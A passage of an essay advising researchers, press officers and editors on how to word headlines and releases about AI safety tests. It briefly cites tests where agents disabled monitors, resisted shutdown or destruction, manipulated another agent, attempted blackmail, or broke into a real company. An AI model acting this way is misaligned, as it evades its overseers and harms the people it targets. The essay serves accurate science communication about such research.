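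Nothing in the first version is false, but an editor short of space could delete the last two sentences of its summary without leaving an obvious gap. In the second version, the condition is the grammatical subject, so deleting "Twelve of 200 simulated office jobs" would leave an incomplete sentence. An editor could still rewrite the sentence, but would have to think about the condition first. No study has tested this technique, so recommending it is a judgment based on evidence that reporters reuse the wording of press releases.

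Press officers may not pay enough attention to where a caveat appears, and people who stop reading after the first paragraph will miss a caveat in the last. In interviews for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, press officers cared whether a release contained caveats but not necessarily where they appeared.

The same sentence can describe real use if "simulated office jobs" becomes "customer sessions". Some events need both labels. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, but the headline "AI hacks company in test" would wrongly suggest that the company was fictional. "AI agents in OpenAI test broke into a real company" avoids this.

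The number of runs matters as well as the percentage. Twelve of 200 and three of 50 are both 6 percent, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the first result is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 10 percent and the second with about 2 to 16 percent. These ranges are too long for a headline but can go in the summary.

In 2025, Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown tests, ran a contest for examples of AI misbehavior, described in *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025). The summary of one winning entry shows how easily a reporter could cut a test's conditions. It begins with an agent that resists destruction and manipulates a second agent into releasing it. Only the next paragraph explains that the first agent's actions were scripted and that the test was about the second agent. A reporter who used only the first paragraph would present scripted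 actions as an AI rebellion.

Other researchers could also copy Turtayev and colleagues, who print the winning prompts in their report and mark in red any wording that may have nudged the model toward misbehaving.

### Verbs, headlines and outside experts

The advice to write "may" in health headlines doesn't work well for headlines about AI tests. "Wine may cause cancer" is a weaker claim than "wine causes cancer", but "AI may disable its monitor" is a prediction about AI in general, which is broader than the finding. The past tense "disabled" is more precise, provided the sentence also makes clear that this happened in a simulation.

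The verb should describe what the researchers observed, without adding a motive the way "plotted" does. If the researchers tested whether a threat of replacement changed the behavior, they can report the result directly: "The agent disabled its monitor more often when it faced replacement." This advice rests mostly on judgment, since the little experimental evidence so far suggests that human-like wording hardly changes people's general views of AI.

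Researchers should also supply a short headline with the release, such as "6% of simulations end with AI agent disabling its monitor". The trial by Adams and colleagues gives this some support, since news headlines were more often accurate when the release had an accurate one. But a supplied headline has to contain the news. OpenAI's headline about the Hugging Face break-in didn't, and reporters wrote their own.

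A label at the top of the press release could help too. Bossema and colleagues describe a British system that labels medical press releases with the type of study, whether it was peer-reviewed, and whether it involved people or animals. A label for AI research could give the setting, the models, the number of runs and who conducted the test. Nobody seems to have tested such labels for AI news.

Outside experts need the prompts and run records before publication so they can answer reporters' questions on the first day. The experts who commented on the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 lacked much of the evidence. In health news, the evidence that independent experts reduce exaggeration is weak, and only about 7 percent of the stories that Bossema and colleagues examined had a new quotation from an outside expert.

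Researchers should voice some of the criticism of their work themselves. Bossema and colleagues cite an experiment with news about cancer research in which readers trusted both the researchers and the reporter more when the researchers pointed out the uncertainties, and less when an outside expert did.

If a headline is still wrong, the researchers should contact the outlet the same day and suggest exact replacement wording. No trial has tested this, but there is evidence that corrections only partly undo the damage. In an abstract experiment with balls and urns, Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) found that a retraction changed people's beliefs roughly a third less than the retracted evidence had. Beliefs about AI may change differently, but the result is a good reason to put more effort into the first version than into the correction.

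### When caution misleads

Too many caveats can hide a serious result. Six percent sounds low, and "in a simulation" may make it sound harmless. But if an agent had the same 6 percent chance of disabling its monitor in every real job, the chance that it would do so at least once in 20 jobs would be

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

The simulation can't show that the real rate is 6 percent, so the release shouldn't present 71 percent as a forecast. But it could explain that a rare failure matters when companies use an agent thousands of times. A sentence about what the result would mean if it held outside the test is more useful than several general warnings about uncertainty.

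Companies can stress caveats to play down a real failure and reassure customers, or omit them to look powerful. Safety groups also want attention. Palisade's contest listed "viral potential" first among its eight criteria, although it also asked for plausible examples that occurred without contrived prompts. Its organizers wanted to raise awareness of AI risks, but rewarding results that spread easily will tend to favor the most dramatic ones.

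Researchers can guard against this by applying the same rule to good news. A claim like "new model never attempts blackmail" needs the setting, the rate and the number of runs just as a bad result does. Researchers can also publish enough detail for outsiders to check the result, since careful wording can't make up for missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, warns that companies' model reports often look like scientific papers but fall short of scientific standards of evidence. Many describe privately developed tests with little documentation.

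Researchers can make accurate wording easier to use in a press release, but this doesn't guarantee a good headline because editors still have to choose that wording. For example, the BBC quoted Anthropic's caveat about its blackmail tests in the article but left it out of the headline.

### What editors can do

If a headline about an AI experiment doesn't make clear that it was an experiment, editors should first add a word such as "simulated" or "test." The Maryland experiment supports adding missing context, though none of its nine headlines was about an AI safety test.

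Quotation marks are no substitute for this. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* reports that British press officers tend to use quotations for claims that go beyond the facts. Readers may not notice the difference between quoted and unquoted claims. Fiona Fox, who runs Britain's Science Media Centre, told a public inquiry into the press that "quotation marks should not be used to dress up overstatement".

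Newsrooms that test headlines for clicks could check every version for accuracy first and test only those that pass. The winning headline might get fewer clicks than an exaggerated one, but the test could no longer select for exaggeration. Nobody seems to have compared newsrooms with and without such a rule, so this suggestion is a judgment.

Letting the reporter approve the headline is also untested. One journalist whom Rony interviewed said that writers suggest headlines and a digital team then makes the final changes for search and clarity. Sending the result back to the reporter would take little time, and the reporter is more likely than the team to remember that the company in the story was fictional. The reporter would also have to approve the versions for search and social media. But approval can't fix a headline that accurately repeats an error in the article, and editors would need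 another solution when the reporter is unavailable.

Bossema and colleagues report that Dutch journalists customarily let the people they interview correct factual errors before publication, while British journalists consider this bad practice. The British objection is stronger when the source is an AI company with a product to sell. A reporter can avoid this problem by asking the researchers specific questions, such as whether any real person received a threat, instead of showing them the article.

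When a published headline is wrong, the outlet should change it and add a note that gives the old wording and explains the error. Without the note, people who saw the old headline won't learn that it was wrong. In an experiment described in *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organization retracted a false story. The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than information from a third party did, but it also reduced their trust in the organization. The experiment had 2,862 participants, according to News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a summary by partners in the research.

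The experiment concerned a false story rather than a misleading headline, so a small headline correction may reduce trust less. Editors who avoid corrections to protect their reputation keep trust that depends on readers not knowing about the mistake. Readers have good reason to trust an outlet's next AI headline a little less if it has just reported fictional blackmail as real.
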